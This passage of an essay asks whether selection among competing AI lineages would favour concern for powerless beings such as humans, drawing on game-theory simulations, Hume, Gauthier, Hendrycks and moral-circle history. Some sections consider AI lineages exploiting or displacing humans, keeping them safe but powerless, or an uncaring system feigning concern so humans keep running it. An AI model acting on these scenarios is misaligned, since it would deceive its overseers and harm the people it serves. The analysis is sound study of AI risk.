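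De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, made two other changes to the simulation, letting agents move to random empty squares and letting some agents remember how particular individuals had treated them. Without movement, agents who judged others by their group made up 75 percent of the population. Once more than 2 percent of agents moved in each round, that share fell to about 20 percent, and most of the others played tit-for-tat with individuals. Agents live for ten rounds on average, so at the 2 percent rate they average only about one move per five lifetimes. Even this is enough to break up the clusters and end the advantage of favoring insiders. When more than 10 percent moved each round, however, cooperation collapsed.

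De and colleagues also compared the fifty US states and found that people in those with more newcomers were more interested in other cultures and less inclined to agree that Americans should always buy American products. The states differ in many other ways, so these correlations support the model only weakly. In the simulation, reciprocity between individuals replaced favoritism, but reciprocity still leaves out those with nothing to give.

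### Repeated dealings and group competition together

Critics of group selection, the theory that competition between groups sustains sacrifice within them, argue that migration soon makes all groups alike. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues largely accept this criticism, but they argue that the usual alternative explanation, repeated interactions, also fails, for a different reason.

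In their game, two agents each have one unit. The first gives any part of it to the second, who then gives back any part of its own unit. Every gift doubles in value when transferred. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for basing each later gift on the partner's latest one. In the simplest form of tit-for-tat, an agent can only help or refuse, but here it can give slightly less than its partner did.

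This freedom undermines cooperation. Populations often evolve generous rules at first, under which agents give more than they have just received until both give everything. An invented example shows how this generosity can break down. Generous agents give 0.6 plus 0.4 times whatever they last received, so two of them settle at giving their full unit, and each gains 1 per exchange. An agent that gives only 0.3 plus 0.4 times what it received settles at giving 0.64 to a generous agent. It receives double the generous agent's gift of 0.86, for a gain of about 1.07. Its strategy spreads, but two such agents give each other only 0.5 and gain 0.5. An agent that gives only 0.4 times what it received can then gain 0.57 from them. Once agents of this last type are common, gifts shrink to nothing.

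Generous agents who cut their gifts more sharply in response to stinginess would have resisted the first step. But while everyone gives the maximum, they never need to respond this way, so selection hardly maintains the trait and it can drift away. Efferson and colleagues call the intermediate strategies "ambiguous reciprocity", because they answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. When their simulations allowed these strategies, cooperation never lasted under repeated dealings alone. Ten times as many exchanges per pair made almost no difference, and adding occasional mistakes didn't make cooperation last either. Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity, *w* > *c*/*b*, remains correct for tit-for-tat against plain defectors, but meeting it doesn't protect cooperation from ambiguous reciprocity.

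Group competition alone did little better. The simulations had 40 groups of 24, and in each generation paired groups might compete for survival, with the richer group favored. Cooperation inside groups evolved only when three conditions held together:

- Eight members of each group migrated per generation, and not sixteen.
- The richer group was very likely to win.
- Migration came before the exchange of gifts, so that the gains were still in the group when it competed.

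If members moved after the exchange, they took their gains with them and could help a rival. A winning group might also face groups founded by its own offspring in the next generation. Those groups would be just as cooperative, so its cooperation would no longer give it an advantage.

These results don't refute Choi and Bowles, who used a migration rate of 25 percent, lower than the 33 and 67 percent that Efferson and colleagues tried. Choi and Bowles also let the number of fighters directly affect who wins. But the comparison suggests that group selection is fragile when it works alone.

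The two mechanisms together were far more robust than either alone. Repeated dealings let generous rules arise, and competition between groups removed those where the rules had started to decay. This worked even when differences between groups made up only about 4 to 7 percent of all the variation in strategies. Agents evolved to start generously with insiders and give more over time, but to start low with outsiders and give back less than they received.

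The agents' stinginess toward outsiders results partly from how the model is set up. Agents deal with insiders repeatedly but meet each outsider only once, so they can't build beneficial relationships across group boundaries. Dealings with outsiders also contribute little to reproductive success, so selection on how agents treat them is weak. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, where members of different groups could reward one another's conduct, people cooperated across group boundaries much more readily.

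Efferson and colleagues compared the evolved strategies with the behavior of people from two farming groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The groups live about 30 kilometers apart, and nobody remembered any hostility between them. Each participant received five kina, roughly half a good day's wage for a laborer, and played the game once, anonymously, with a partner whose group they knew. Of the first movers, 36 faced an insider and 37 an outsider, and the odds of a larger gift were about six times as high with an insider. Second movers decided in advance how they would respond to every possible gift. They tended to give back more than they received when the first mover was an insider, and less when the first mover was an outsider.

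In the simulations, only repeated dealings combined with group competition regularly produced this pattern. That is evidence for the combination, but it comes from a single pair of groups. People might well behave the same way, whatever their ancestors went through, if they had learned from experience that neighbors return favors more often than strangers do.

### From favoritism to hostility

The participants in Papua New Guinea gave outsiders less, but the game didn't let them attack anyone. Giving outsiders less is in-group favoritism, which is milder than parochial altruism. It matters whether people show favoritism or hostility, because selection for hostility would make outsiders targets, while selection for favoritism would only leave them without help.

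Laboratory games can separate loyalty to one's own group from hostility to outsiders. In one game reviewed in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022), members of two three-person groups divide their money between two pools. Both pools benefit the contributor's own group equally, but one also takes money from the other group, so the only reason to choose it is to hurt outsiders. In more than 20 experiments across the United States, Europe and the Middle East, people paid into both pools, but they paid less into the harmful one and did so less consistently. In other experiments, people were as likely to withhold cooperation from strangers as from members of another group. Favoritism may therefore consist mainly of extra cooperation with insiders, from whom people expect something in return.

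The two halves of parochial altruism, altruism within groups and hostility between them, do not always appear together either. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* describes the evidence for a link between them as mixed in both small-scale and industrialized societies. An earlier experiment in Papua New Guinea, which Choi and Bowles cite, found both. People gave more to members of their own language group, and they punished outsiders more severely than insiders for being ungenerous to an insider.

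Much of the hostility that experiments find looks defensive. De Dreu and colleagues cite studies where people struck first because they feared an attack, and where they harmed outsiders more when those outsiders could do them more harm. In the model of war, by contrast, parochial agents inherit their hostility and are hostile however peaceful the other side is. A population whose members attack only when threatened could become peaceful without any change in its traits if the threat went away. Two such populations could also fight a war that neither wanted if each mistook the other's defensive preparations for a plan to attack.

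In some of these experiments, people also rewarded group members who took an aggressive stance toward outsiders, and elected them as leaders. Status gained this way makes up for part of what a fighter loses by fighting, so aggression is easier to sustain than in Choi and Bowles's model, where fighters get no such reward.

Groups are more likely to attack when their resources are insecure, even if the other side poses no threat. De Dreu and colleagues describe contests where any money that players did not invest in fighting might be destroyed at random. The uncertainty made players more stressed, and they attacked the other group harder. Defenders did not invest more in protecting themselves, so the attacks often succeeded.

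## Whether selection for cooperation reaches those with nothing to offer

Reciprocity and the risk of retaliation protect only beings that can return help or fight back, and many moral patients can do neither. A caged animal or an obsolete program that can still suffer may matter a great deal morally, yet no lineage would lose a trading partner or start a war by neglecting it. The difficulty comes down to a short argument:

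1. Selection favors helping a being only if the help brings resources or copies back to the helper, or to others who share the helper's traits.
2. Help brings something back only if the recipient can repay it, if the recipient would retaliate without it, or if third parties reward it.
3. Some moral patients can neither repay nor retaliate, and nobody rewards those who help them.
4. Selection therefore doesn't favor helping these beings, and it works against helping them whenever the help costs anything.

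An agent might still care about the powerless for reasons unrelated to selection, but it would fall behind whenever it acted on that concern. Most replies to the argument are that kindness to the powerless is rewarded after all, or that the disadvantage is too small to matter.

### Hume's creatures and Gauthier's bargain

In *Of Justice*, Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel its resentment. Hume thinks that "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would place no restraint on us. They could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and our compassion would be their only protection. In Hume's view, rules of property and fair dealing exist because they are useful to society, and they are of no use to a side that has nothing to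 fear or gain from the other.

Hume's distinction between justice and humanity is close to the one between the two circles. Justice sets the terms of cooperation, while humanity is concern for others regardless of what they can do for us. The rules of justice that keep the peace within a family can extend to several families once they form one society, and to several societies once they trade, but they don't extend to those with whom we have no dealings.

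Compassion doesn't reliably protect those who are too weak to resist. Hume observes that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves so superior to Native Americans that they could treat them as a helpless species, and that they abandoned compassion as well as justice. Native Americans could in fact both fight and trade. The strong often decide who counts as powerless, and they can misjudge this in their own favor.

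The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive a whole morality from mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that he asks what rules self-interested agents would agree to if each knew its own strengths. They have a reason to agree because cooperation produces a surplus over what they could make separately. Each party measures its concession as a fraction of the most it could hope to gain, and the parties settle on terms that make the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

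Suppose that lineage A can produce 10 units alone, lineage B can produce 4, and together they can produce 20, a surplus of 6. If a lineage's concession is the share of the surplus it gives up, an equal split keeps the larger concession as small as possible and leaves A with 13 and B with 7. But suppose B's skills go out of date. If the two can produce only 14.2 together, each gains just 0.1 from the agreement, and if working together adds nothing, there is no surplus to divide.

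A could also take B's 4 units by force. If the fight used up 2 units, A would gain 2, which is less than the 3 it gained from the original agreement but far more than 0.1. Gauthier rules this out by requiring a fair starting point, where no party has gained by making another worse off. His reason is that victims of coercion couldn't be relied on to keep the bargain afterward. That gives A no reason to hold back if it doesn't need B to keep any bargain.

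The theory is hard to accept as an account of what we owe one another, and the encyclopedia treats its exclusion of the powerless as a serious problem. But as a prediction about competing lineages, it requires only that they bargain for advantage.

Some philosophers have looked for ways to include the weak in the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lawrence Becker's argument that everyone gains by accommodating disabled people, since many already contribute or could do so with accommodation. For those who can't contribute, Becker proposes insurance that guarantees decent care to anyone who comes to need it. AI descendants might want similar insurance against their own breakdown. But a lineage that knew its risk was low would refuse to pay the same premium as the others, and the insurance wouldn't cover a being that never had anything to pay in.

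Those with no power might do better if someone powerful cares about them. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that a morality of mutual advantage can be more inclusive than Gauthier sometimes suggested, and can require decent treatment for many animals. For example, someone could refuse to join an agreement unless the other side accepts duties to a pet dog. Similarly, a lineage that cared about humans could make their safety a condition of trade. If B would gain 0.5 by clearing humans off their land, A could give B 0.5 out of its own gain of 3 to leave them alone.

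Such protection lasts only while A cares about humans and can compensate B for sparing them. Once B knows that A cares, it can also threaten humans to demand more than 0.5, perhaps all 3 units that A gains from the agreement. The philosopher Susan Dimock raises a similar worry about people: if bargainers' feelings for others count in the negotiation, the other side can exploit those feelings. She worries especially about women, whom many cultures train to put others first.

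Cooperation among the strong can also harm those outside it. Carole Pateman describes patriarchy as an implicit contract among men to dominate women, and Charles Mills describes white supremacy as an implicit contract among white people to dominate everyone else. The people dominated under these contracts had plenty to offer. AI lineages that cooperated closely might likewise find it easier to exploit humans together than alone, even while human labor was still valuable.

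### Cooperative agents, with or without humans

People who hope AI descendants will treat humans well often predict both that cooperative agents will dominate the future and that these agents will cooperate with humans.

The case for the first prediction is strong. Single cells joined to form multicellular bodies, and societies that trade and keep the peace tend to grow richer than those that don't. We can also measure much of what cooperation achieves, such as higher incomes and longer lives, without relying on any particular moral view.

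The second prediction is harder to support with past trends. People use their current standards to judge whether moral circles have widened, so history would look like steady progress toward those standards even if they had changed only through fashion. Much of the actual widening may also have followed changes in incentives, which could just as easily lead AI descendants to leave humans out.

AI descendants might also include humans in their moral circle without cooperating with them. In some countries, parents now let children wander much less far on their own than earlier generations did. They do this out of care, but it puts safety ahead of freedom. An AI lineage might care for humans in the same way, keeping them healthy and safe but giving them no say in how they live.

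### Kindness as a rule of thumb

Selection for cooperation could favor concern even for the powerless, because finding out whether each new acquaintance could ever return a favor takes time and information. An agent might do better to be kind to everyone and accept that some of its kindness will not be returned.

Suppose that helping uses 1 unit of an agent's resources, that 5 percent of the beings it meets can never return the help, and that identifying them uses 0.1 units per meeting. An agent that helps everyone loses an average of 0.05 units per meeting on those who can't return help, while an agent that checks first uses 0.1 units. Checking is worthwhile only if it uses less than the resources needed to help one being, multiplied by the share of beings who can't return help.

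A rule like this can turn into sincere concern. An agent with many partners has to keep track of what they all want, and it may be simpler to give weight to their interests directly than to work out how each one affects its own advantage. Gauthier similarly suggested that living under fair cooperation shapes people's character until they no longer keep agreements just for gain. An agent with such a character might still care about its partners after they stopped being useful, and might also care about other beings who resembled them.

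But the powerless often belong to kinds that are easy to recognize. An agent that knows chickens don't return favors doesn't need to check each chicken. If learning this takes 100 units of effort and the agent then meets a million chickens, that is only 0.0001 units per meeting. The rule "be kind to anyone in the trading network" may be as easy to follow as "be kind to anyone", and it wastes fewer resources.

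Rules of thumb are also better suited to small decisions than to large ones. Hardly anyone calculates the benefits before holding a door open. But a lineage deciding whether to cover a forest with data centers would have good reason to calculate, and the animals living there could offer it nothing in return for sparing the forest.

This route therefore works best for small kindnesses to beings who look like possible partners. Such kindnesses could last a long time because selection acts slowly on small disadvantages, as in the opening example of two rival lineages.

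### Kindness as evidence of a good partner

Concern for the weak might also benefit those who show it, because others are watching. Baumard and colleagues expected partners to prefer the sincere Ann to the calculating Bob, and how the two treat those who can't return a favor could help others tell them apart. A potential partner might wonder how Ann or Bob would treat it if it broke down or lost its wealth, and how they treat beings already in that position is relevant evidence.

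However, Bob can be kind to the weak when others are watching. His kindness uses the same resources as Ann's, so observers learn more from what the two do when they expect nobody to find out. Suppose secretly neglecting a powerless being saves Bob 1 unit of resources, but he would lose partnerships worth 20 units if exposed. On average, he gains from neglect if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 20. If the chance is higher, Ann does better than Bob, and selection favors agents who are kind in private too.

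Even then, potential partners mainly want to know how an agent treats its partners. A lineage that honors every contract but shows no mercy to anyone it has no contract with could be a perfectly reliable partner. Members of a criminal gang can trust one another while they prey on everyone else. Kindness to the weak is evidence of loyalty to partners only as far as the same disposition produces both. The two may be linked in humans, who seem to draw on the same sympathy for both, but artificial minds might not be built that way.

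Promises could extend protection a little further. Humans still have much to offer AI systems, so they might trade their help now for protection later. Once humans had nothing left to offer, they couldn't enforce the agreement themselves, but other AI lineages might avoid a partner that had broken its word. This would work only if those lineages saw a promise to humans as similar to a promise to them. If every lineage stood to gain from humanity's land, they could all agree to treat the old promises as void, and breaking them would damage nobody's reputation.

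### Kindness when it is cheap

Agents with abundant resources can be kind while giving up little. Hume supposed that if nature supplied everything anyone could want, justice would have no use, but every other social virtue would flourish. AI descendants could become so rich that sparing humans would take almost none of their resources. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a lineage that captured all the rest and left Earth's share alone would grow almost as fast as if it had taken everything.

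Even kindness that takes few resources needs a motive. A lineage that gave no weight to human interests would have no reason to leave Earth its sunlight if it had any other use for it. The route therefore depends on some initial concern for humans, though a little might be enough. People's treatment of animals weakly supports the idea that wealth makes concern more effective, since richer people can pay for better conditions. It gives less support to the idea that intelligence does. Many people who buy factory-farmed chicken know roughly how the birds live, and price seems to affect their choices more than moral argument does.

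Wealth also has to last, and it might not if minds that copy themselves turned every surplus into more minds. The lineage could become enormous while each member had only enough to keep running. Hume thought that even the rules of justice stop applying in such scarcity, and he doubted that anyone would blame shipwreck survivors for seizing whatever they needed to stay alive.

Sparing humans also requires the greatest sacrifice at the beginning. Before a lineage has built much in space, almost all the resources within its reach are on Earth, where humans and other animals live. If it took those resources first and became generous only after it was rich, it would be too late to help those humans and animals.

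### Why AI altruism might leave humans out

Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms that made humans cooperative and argues that they would not make AIs altruistic toward humans. Through reciprocity, AIs would cooperate with humans only while humans had something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return, and AIs that far surpassed humans might similarly cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

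Kin selection favors help to relatives, who are likely to share the helper's traits. The standard condition is *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *c* is the helper's loss and *b* is the relative's gain. For full siblings, *r* is one half, so selection favors a sacrifice that gives a sibling more than twice what the helper loses. Between exact copies of an AI, *r* is 1, so any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses would spread. Between an AI and a human, *r* is effectively zero, so no benefit to the human would be large enough for kin selection to favor the help. Hendrycks adds that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us the way we treat cows.

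Group selection could favor mixed groups of AIs and humans, but only if the humans made those groups more successful. If they didn't, AIs would do better in groups of their own. Competition between groups might then make their members more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often kind within their own troop and vicious toward others.

Singer hopes that reasoning will widen moral circles even to those who can offer nothing in return. Hendrycks answers that this hope depends on three assumptions: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs that know them will act on them. A utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total happiness, could include humans in its moral circle, give their interests full weight, and still replace them with artificial minds that produced more happiness from the same energy.

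Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biological sense, which doesn't depend on motives. Selection for selfishness could therefore favor sincere concern for humans as long as humans decide which systems to run, because they are more likely to shut down systems that don't seem to care about them. An uncaring system could pretend to care, but pretending would take effort and might fail. This argument no longer applies if humans stop deciding which systems to run.

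Another reply is that groups of altruists can outcompete groups of egoists. The earlier public-goods example supports this, but the outcome for the powerless depends on which altruists are competing. Suppose the same rules apply, except that each helper in one group gives up another half a copy per generation to look after powerless outsiders.

| Group of ten | Copies per generation |
|---|---|
| Egoists | 20 |
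| Helpers who help only one another | 60 |
| Helpers who also look after powerless outsiders | 55 |

The caring group grows much faster than the egoists but more slowly than helpers who give nothing to outsiders. If the two groups of helpers start at the same size and keep growing at these rates, the caring group is 42 percent as large as the other after ten generations and about 1 percent as large after fifty.

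Altruists also have to keep egoists out. Among animals, an egoist can enter a group of altruists by deception or be born into it through mutation. AIs might prevent both by inspecting one another's code and making sure their successors share their goals. But groups loyal only to themselves could do the same, so these methods would not narrow the gap between 55 and 60.

### What concern costs a growing lineage

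A caring lineage loses ground at a rate that depends on how much it gives away and how quickly the lineages are growing. As an illustration, imagine two lineages that start at the same size and would each grow at a continuous rate *g* per year if they reinvested everything. One does so. The other gives a share *s* of what it could have reinvested to outsiders who return nothing, so it grows at *g*(1 − *s*). After *T* years, the size of the caring lineage relative to its rival is

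e^(*g*(1 − *s*)*T*) / e^(*gT*) = e^(−*gsT*).

With growth of 10 percent a year, this gives:

| Share given to outsiders | Relative size after 1,000 years | Time to fall to half the rival's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 6,900 years |
| 1% | 0.37 | 690 years |
| 5% | 0.007 | 140 years |

The same calculation applies to a lineage that refuses to exploit outsiders. If exploiting them would raise a rival's growth from 10 percent to 10.1 percent, the lineage that refuses would fall as far behind over a thousand years as one that gives away 1 percent.

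These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because nothing physical could grow at 10 percent a year for a thousand years, which would multiply its size by more than 10⁴³. If the rival grows by a factor of *F* over the whole period, the relative size of the caring lineage is *F*^(−*s*), however long the growth takes. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun's entire output is about 2 × 10¹³ times that. If the rival grew by that factor, a lineage that gave away 1 percent throughout would finish at 74 percent of its rival's size, and one that gave away 5 percent would finish at 22 percent.

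The caring lineage would then be smaller but far from extinct, and it could spend all its remaining wealth as it liked. This assumes that each lineage can keep what it has when growth stops. If lineages can still take hardware and energy from one another, small differences will keep compounding, and the rival, being larger, will start with an advantage.

### Growing first and helping later

A caring lineage could keep pace with its rival by reinvesting everything during the race, then help outsiders once it is over. This is an example of what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's means of gaining power and so suffer no built-in disadvantage. A lineage that wants to create happy minds and one that wants to make paperclips both need resources, and they could gather them in the same way. Hume describes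 a virtuous man who falls among ruffians and, while he is with them, can only arm himself and look to his own survival.

Postponing also makes the eventual gift larger. One unit reinvested continuously at 10 percent a year becomes about 22,000 units after a century. But those who need help during that century get nothing. Until it gives, the lineage behaves exactly as an uncaring one would, so selection does not preserve its concern, which could fade through small changes from one generation to the next. And if rivals are still growing when it starts to give, it will begin to fall behind.

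Postponement fails altogether against some rivals. Most lineages would want resources to do something with them. If two such lineages were each burning half of every star system they reached to get to the next one sooner, both would be better off if they agreed to slow down. Better ways of making binding agreements might let them do so. But a lineage that valued only its own growth would have no reason to agree, because it would have no other use for the resources it burned. To keep up with it, a caring lineage would have to burn the resources it was saving for others.

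Postponement also doesn't help when exploitation itself gives a competitive advantage. Suppose the most productive workers are minds that suffer. A lineage that cares about suffering would have to either create such workers, causing the harm it wants to prevent, or grow more slowly. Later generosity wouldn't undo the workers' suffering. A lineage that refuses to lie or steal faces a similar choice, as does one that has to defend fragile beings whom a rival can threaten.

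How serious these failures are depends on which rivals appear. One can imagine a rival with some advantage over almost any set of values, but real competition may never produce that rival. A ruthless lineage could also have weaknesses, such as difficulty finding allies. Still, selection does push toward ruthlessness, because a lineage that comes to value growth for its own sake has less reason to spend resources on anything else.

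Much also depends on whether territory is easier to defend than to conquer. If defense is much easier, a lineage that values only growth could take what nobody else had reached, but not what a caring lineage already held. If attackers have the advantage, even a caring lineage that had finished growing would have to keep devoting resources to weapons, and it couldn't negotiate disarmament with a rival that wanted to expand no matter what.

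Other lineages might try to prevent such rivals from arising, or limit how fast anyone could grow. To succeed, they would have to watch every lineage, including their own branches, for as long as the danger lasted. Any enforcer powerful enough to do that could also ignore everyone else, so the powerless would again depend on the enforcer's compassion.

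## What human history shows about when moral circles widen

Human groups have competed throughout recorded history, yet some beings with little power, such as enslaved people and laboratory animals, have gained protection. One explanation is slack, meaning wealth and security beyond what people need to survive. People with slack give up little by caring about outsiders. Another explanation is that societies that treated more people fairly grew richer and stronger, and their rivals copied them, joined them or lost to them. Harsh competition among AI descendants should narrow their moral circles if slack widened human ones, but should widen them, at least toward useful partners, if fairness spread because it made societies more competitive. If human circles have only shifted, taking in some beings while dropping others, there is no general trend to explain.

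### Inclusion as a luxury

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell make a detailed case that slack helps moral circles widen. They compare exclusive morality, which limits concern to one's own group, to the armor of water fleas. Some water fleas grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while they are developing. The armor slows them down and takes energy to build, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusive morality works in much the same way, and that people who grow up among signs of threat from outsiders tend to develop it more than people who don't. It has drawbacks too, since a group that distrusts all strangers misses out on trade, marriages and alliances, and gets into more fights. The response varies by degree, and the same morality can include some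 outsiders and exclude others.

Three conditions that were common among early humans turn the dial toward exclusion:

- Groups compete for scarce resources and produce so little that sharing with outsiders is dangerous.
- No markets or security arrangements help groups to cooperate peacefully.
- Outsiders may carry unfamiliar diseases, or may join the group and take from it without contributing.

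Because widespread inclusion depends on escaping these conditions, Buchanan and Powell call it a luxury good.

Selection would not have made human attitudes toward outsiders flexible if hostility had always been an advantage. Buchanan and Powell point out that early humans traded over long distances, married into other groups and formed military alliances, so groups that could set hostility aside did better than groups that couldn't. To that extent, competition favored openness. But Buchanan and Powell expect that self-interest governed most of these dealings. Selection would then have widened the circle of cooperation, and the flexibility it produced could widen moral circles only much later.

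Bonobos are only one case, but they may show that natural selection can favor tolerance once food is secure. Chimpanzees live on scarce, scattered food and raid and kill their neighbors, while bonobos have plentiful food that stays in one place, and their groups are fairly peaceful. Bonobos also have smaller teeth and shorter faces, traits that also appear in animals bred for tameness. Buchanan and Powell take this as a sign that bonobos became peaceful after they split from chimpanzees, and that plentiful food was the reason.

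Condemnation of slavery and concern for animals became widespread only recently, roughly alongside the gains in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Moral circles also narrow. Racism and xenophobia tend to rise in severe economic downturns, and distrust of outsiders grows where a state has collapsed. Outbreaks of deadly disease lead people to support harsh policies toward foreigners, even in rich countries far from the outbreak. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, describe studies in which exposure to war affected people's parochialism if they were between about 7 and 20 years old at the time, but not if they were younger or older. This is consistent with people setting their level of parochialism while growing up.

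Downturns and epidemics are better evidence of how security affects moral circles than the timing of abolition is, because they change a society's security within a few years while most of its institutions stay the same. Eighteenth-century Britain changed in many ways besides becoming wealthier. Campaigners against slavery arranged speaking tours where freed slaves refuted the claim that Africans could not reason, sent artists to draw the conditions on slave ships, and gave clergymen ready-made sermons. All this depended on printing, literacy and a government that responded to public opinion. Buchanan and Powell therefore treat prosperity and security as necessary but not sufficient for such a change. Security also can't simply mean peace, since Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, in the middle of a long war with Napoleonic France, although the danger of invasion had receded after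 Trafalgar two years earlier.

Enslaved people could also revolt, so abolition is not a pure case of concern for the powerless. The movement to protect animals is closer to one, because none of the pressure came from the victims. But Jains, Hindus and Buddhists were avoiding meat long before the modern rise in productivity. Buchanan and Powell answer that these believers may have abstained to escape the cycle of reincarnation, not because they thought animals mattered in their own right. This answer is not fully convincing, since a doctrine that harming an animal damages one's own soul seems to assume that the harm is wrong. At the least, these traditions suggest that restraint toward animals can last without modern wealth.

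### How circles shrink again

Buchanan and Powell argue that believing they are in danger is enough to narrow people's moral concern, even when the belief is false. For early humans, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only a lost opportunity. If, for example, the first mistake loses 100 units and the second loses 2, avoiding strangers is the better policy whenever more than about 2 percent of them are dangerous. Natural selection under these conditions would produce people who often see threats where there are none and who readily blame a whole group for one member's violence.

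Propagandists exploit this tendency. The Nazis depicted Jews as plague-carrying rats, and propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches. Both images suggest infection and present the victims as not human. A manual in Nazi Germany told teachers to instill the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Eugenicists in several countries turned the same fear against members of their own societies, warning that people with supposedly defective heredity would multiply and drain everyone else's wealth. Some predicted a return to primitive scarcity.

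A belief in ruthless competition can have the same effect. Before the Second World War, many leaders in Germany, Italy and Japan thought that nations had to dominate or perish, and that a country had to control all the resources its economy needed. If both beliefs had been true, attacking first would have made sense. These governments wrecked much of the existing international cooperation, which made the world more like the one they had imagined. Their democratic opponents then produced dehumanizing propaganda of their own and bombed civilians in German and Japanese cities. AI lineages that expected a fight to the death could likewise bring one about, even if there were enough resources for all.

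This part of the theory is also its weak point. If a false belief in danger is enough to narrow concern, almost any narrowing in a rich, safe society fits the theory, because someone there will have felt threatened. Buchanan and Powell also allow that old norms can survive long after conditions improve, which would explain many of the remaining exceptions. They answer that philosophers of science no longer judge theories by whether a single observation could refute them, and that theirs explains many facts at once. That is a fair defense of the theory as a framework, but to show that threat narrows concern, researchers would have to first measure how threatened people feel and then see whose concern shrinks.

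### Markets and fairness to strangers

Buchanan and Powell also rely on experiments that could equally support competitive success as an explanation. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) studied 2,148 people from 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, office and factory workers in Accra and residents of a town in Missouri. They measured a community's market integration as the average share of calories that its households bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. It ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 percent in Accra and Missouri.

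Participants played up to three games, once each and anonymously, with about a day's local wage at stake. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the third-party punishment game, an observer can give up some of their own money to fine a player for an unfair division.

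| Game | Average offer, lowest to highest population | Predicted increase from buying no food to buying all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 26–47% | 17 percentage points |
| Ultimatum | 25–51% | 10 percentage points |
| Third-party punishment | 20–43% | 11 percentage points |

The predictions control for age, education, income, religion and other measured factors. Followers of Islam or Christianity also offered more in two of the games, but this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between continents. Larger communities punished unfair offers more. Henrich and colleagues think this is because reputation works less well when people can't keep track of one another.

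The researchers explain the results by competition between societies. Fair dealing with strangers makes trade easier, so societies with norms of fairness prospered, and the norms spread through conquest, imitation and the decisions of leaders. Market integration predicted offers in the dictator and ultimatum games, but neither a participant's own income nor the household's wealth did, which counts against slack as the explanation. Henrich and colleagues' *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective*, which reported an earlier round of the project, also found no consistent effect of individual economic circumstances. Regular dealings with strangers seem to matter more here than having money to spare. But household wealth is a poor measure of how safe people feel, so the experiments do not rule out an effect of security.

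In the experiments, market integration correlates with higher offers in the dictator game and accounts for 52 percent of the variation in average offers between populations. But all the measured factors together account for only about 10 percent of the variation between individuals, and two populations in New Guinea made fairly high offers despite buying little of their food. Fairness might also be a cause of trade as well as an effect, since fair-minded communities might find it easier to enter markets.

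Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace raised another objection after studying villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people in India. They found differences between villages that they considered comparable to those between Henrich's populations, and they argued that local ecology and demography, not culture, might explain both. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (2012) with a breakdown of their own data. Differences between populations accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation in dictator-game offers and 23.5 percent in ultimatum-game offers, while differences between communities within a population accounted for 4.5 and 3 percent. These figures answer the claim that the two kinds of difference are similar in size, but they don't rule out ecology as a deeper cause, because Henrich and colleagues accept that norms adapt to local conditions.

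How much people offer may also depend on the procedure. A later study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia, *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared in the Dictator Game*, found an average offer of 5.9 percent, while an earlier one had found 32 percent. That gap is larger than the range of averages across the 15 populations. The stakes were smaller in the later study, and the earlier participants had played several games in a row, which may have made them think about reciprocity. Exact offers are therefore less trustworthy than the overall pattern across many populations.

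Folklore provides similar evidence. *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* describes an analysis of folklore from 943 pre-industrial groups, in which groups with more trade told more stories about trust, helpful behavior and universal moral values. Stories reflect attitudes more directly than offers in a game do, but they too may describe ideals that people ignored.

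Markets often arrive with a power that stops people from fighting. In the nineteenth century, the Iban of Borneo took heads from neighboring groups to cure the sick and rescue souls, and they defined their own group partly as the people who did not take one another's heads. Colonial and later state governments banned headhunting by force. Many Iban now work alongside people from groups they once fought, and identify as Malaysians as well as Iban. Hruschka and Henrich use the case to show how fast group boundaries can move. It also shows that a society can become more inclusive because a stronger one has suppressed its competition with its neighbors.

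### Beings who have left the circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern argues that people think moral circles have steadily widened because they overlook the beings that modern societies have dropped from them. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles about affairs of state and gave their gods treasure, land and food. Modern believers rarely let a sacred site block a profitable building project. Snakes were once among the most common sacred animals, and medieval courts tried rats and sometimes acquitted them. The status of infants and fetuses has moved back and forth, as some societies required killing deformed newborns and others banned abortion. Prisoners no longer face public torture, but Gwern cites an estimate that at least 50,000 American men are in solitary confinement on any given day.

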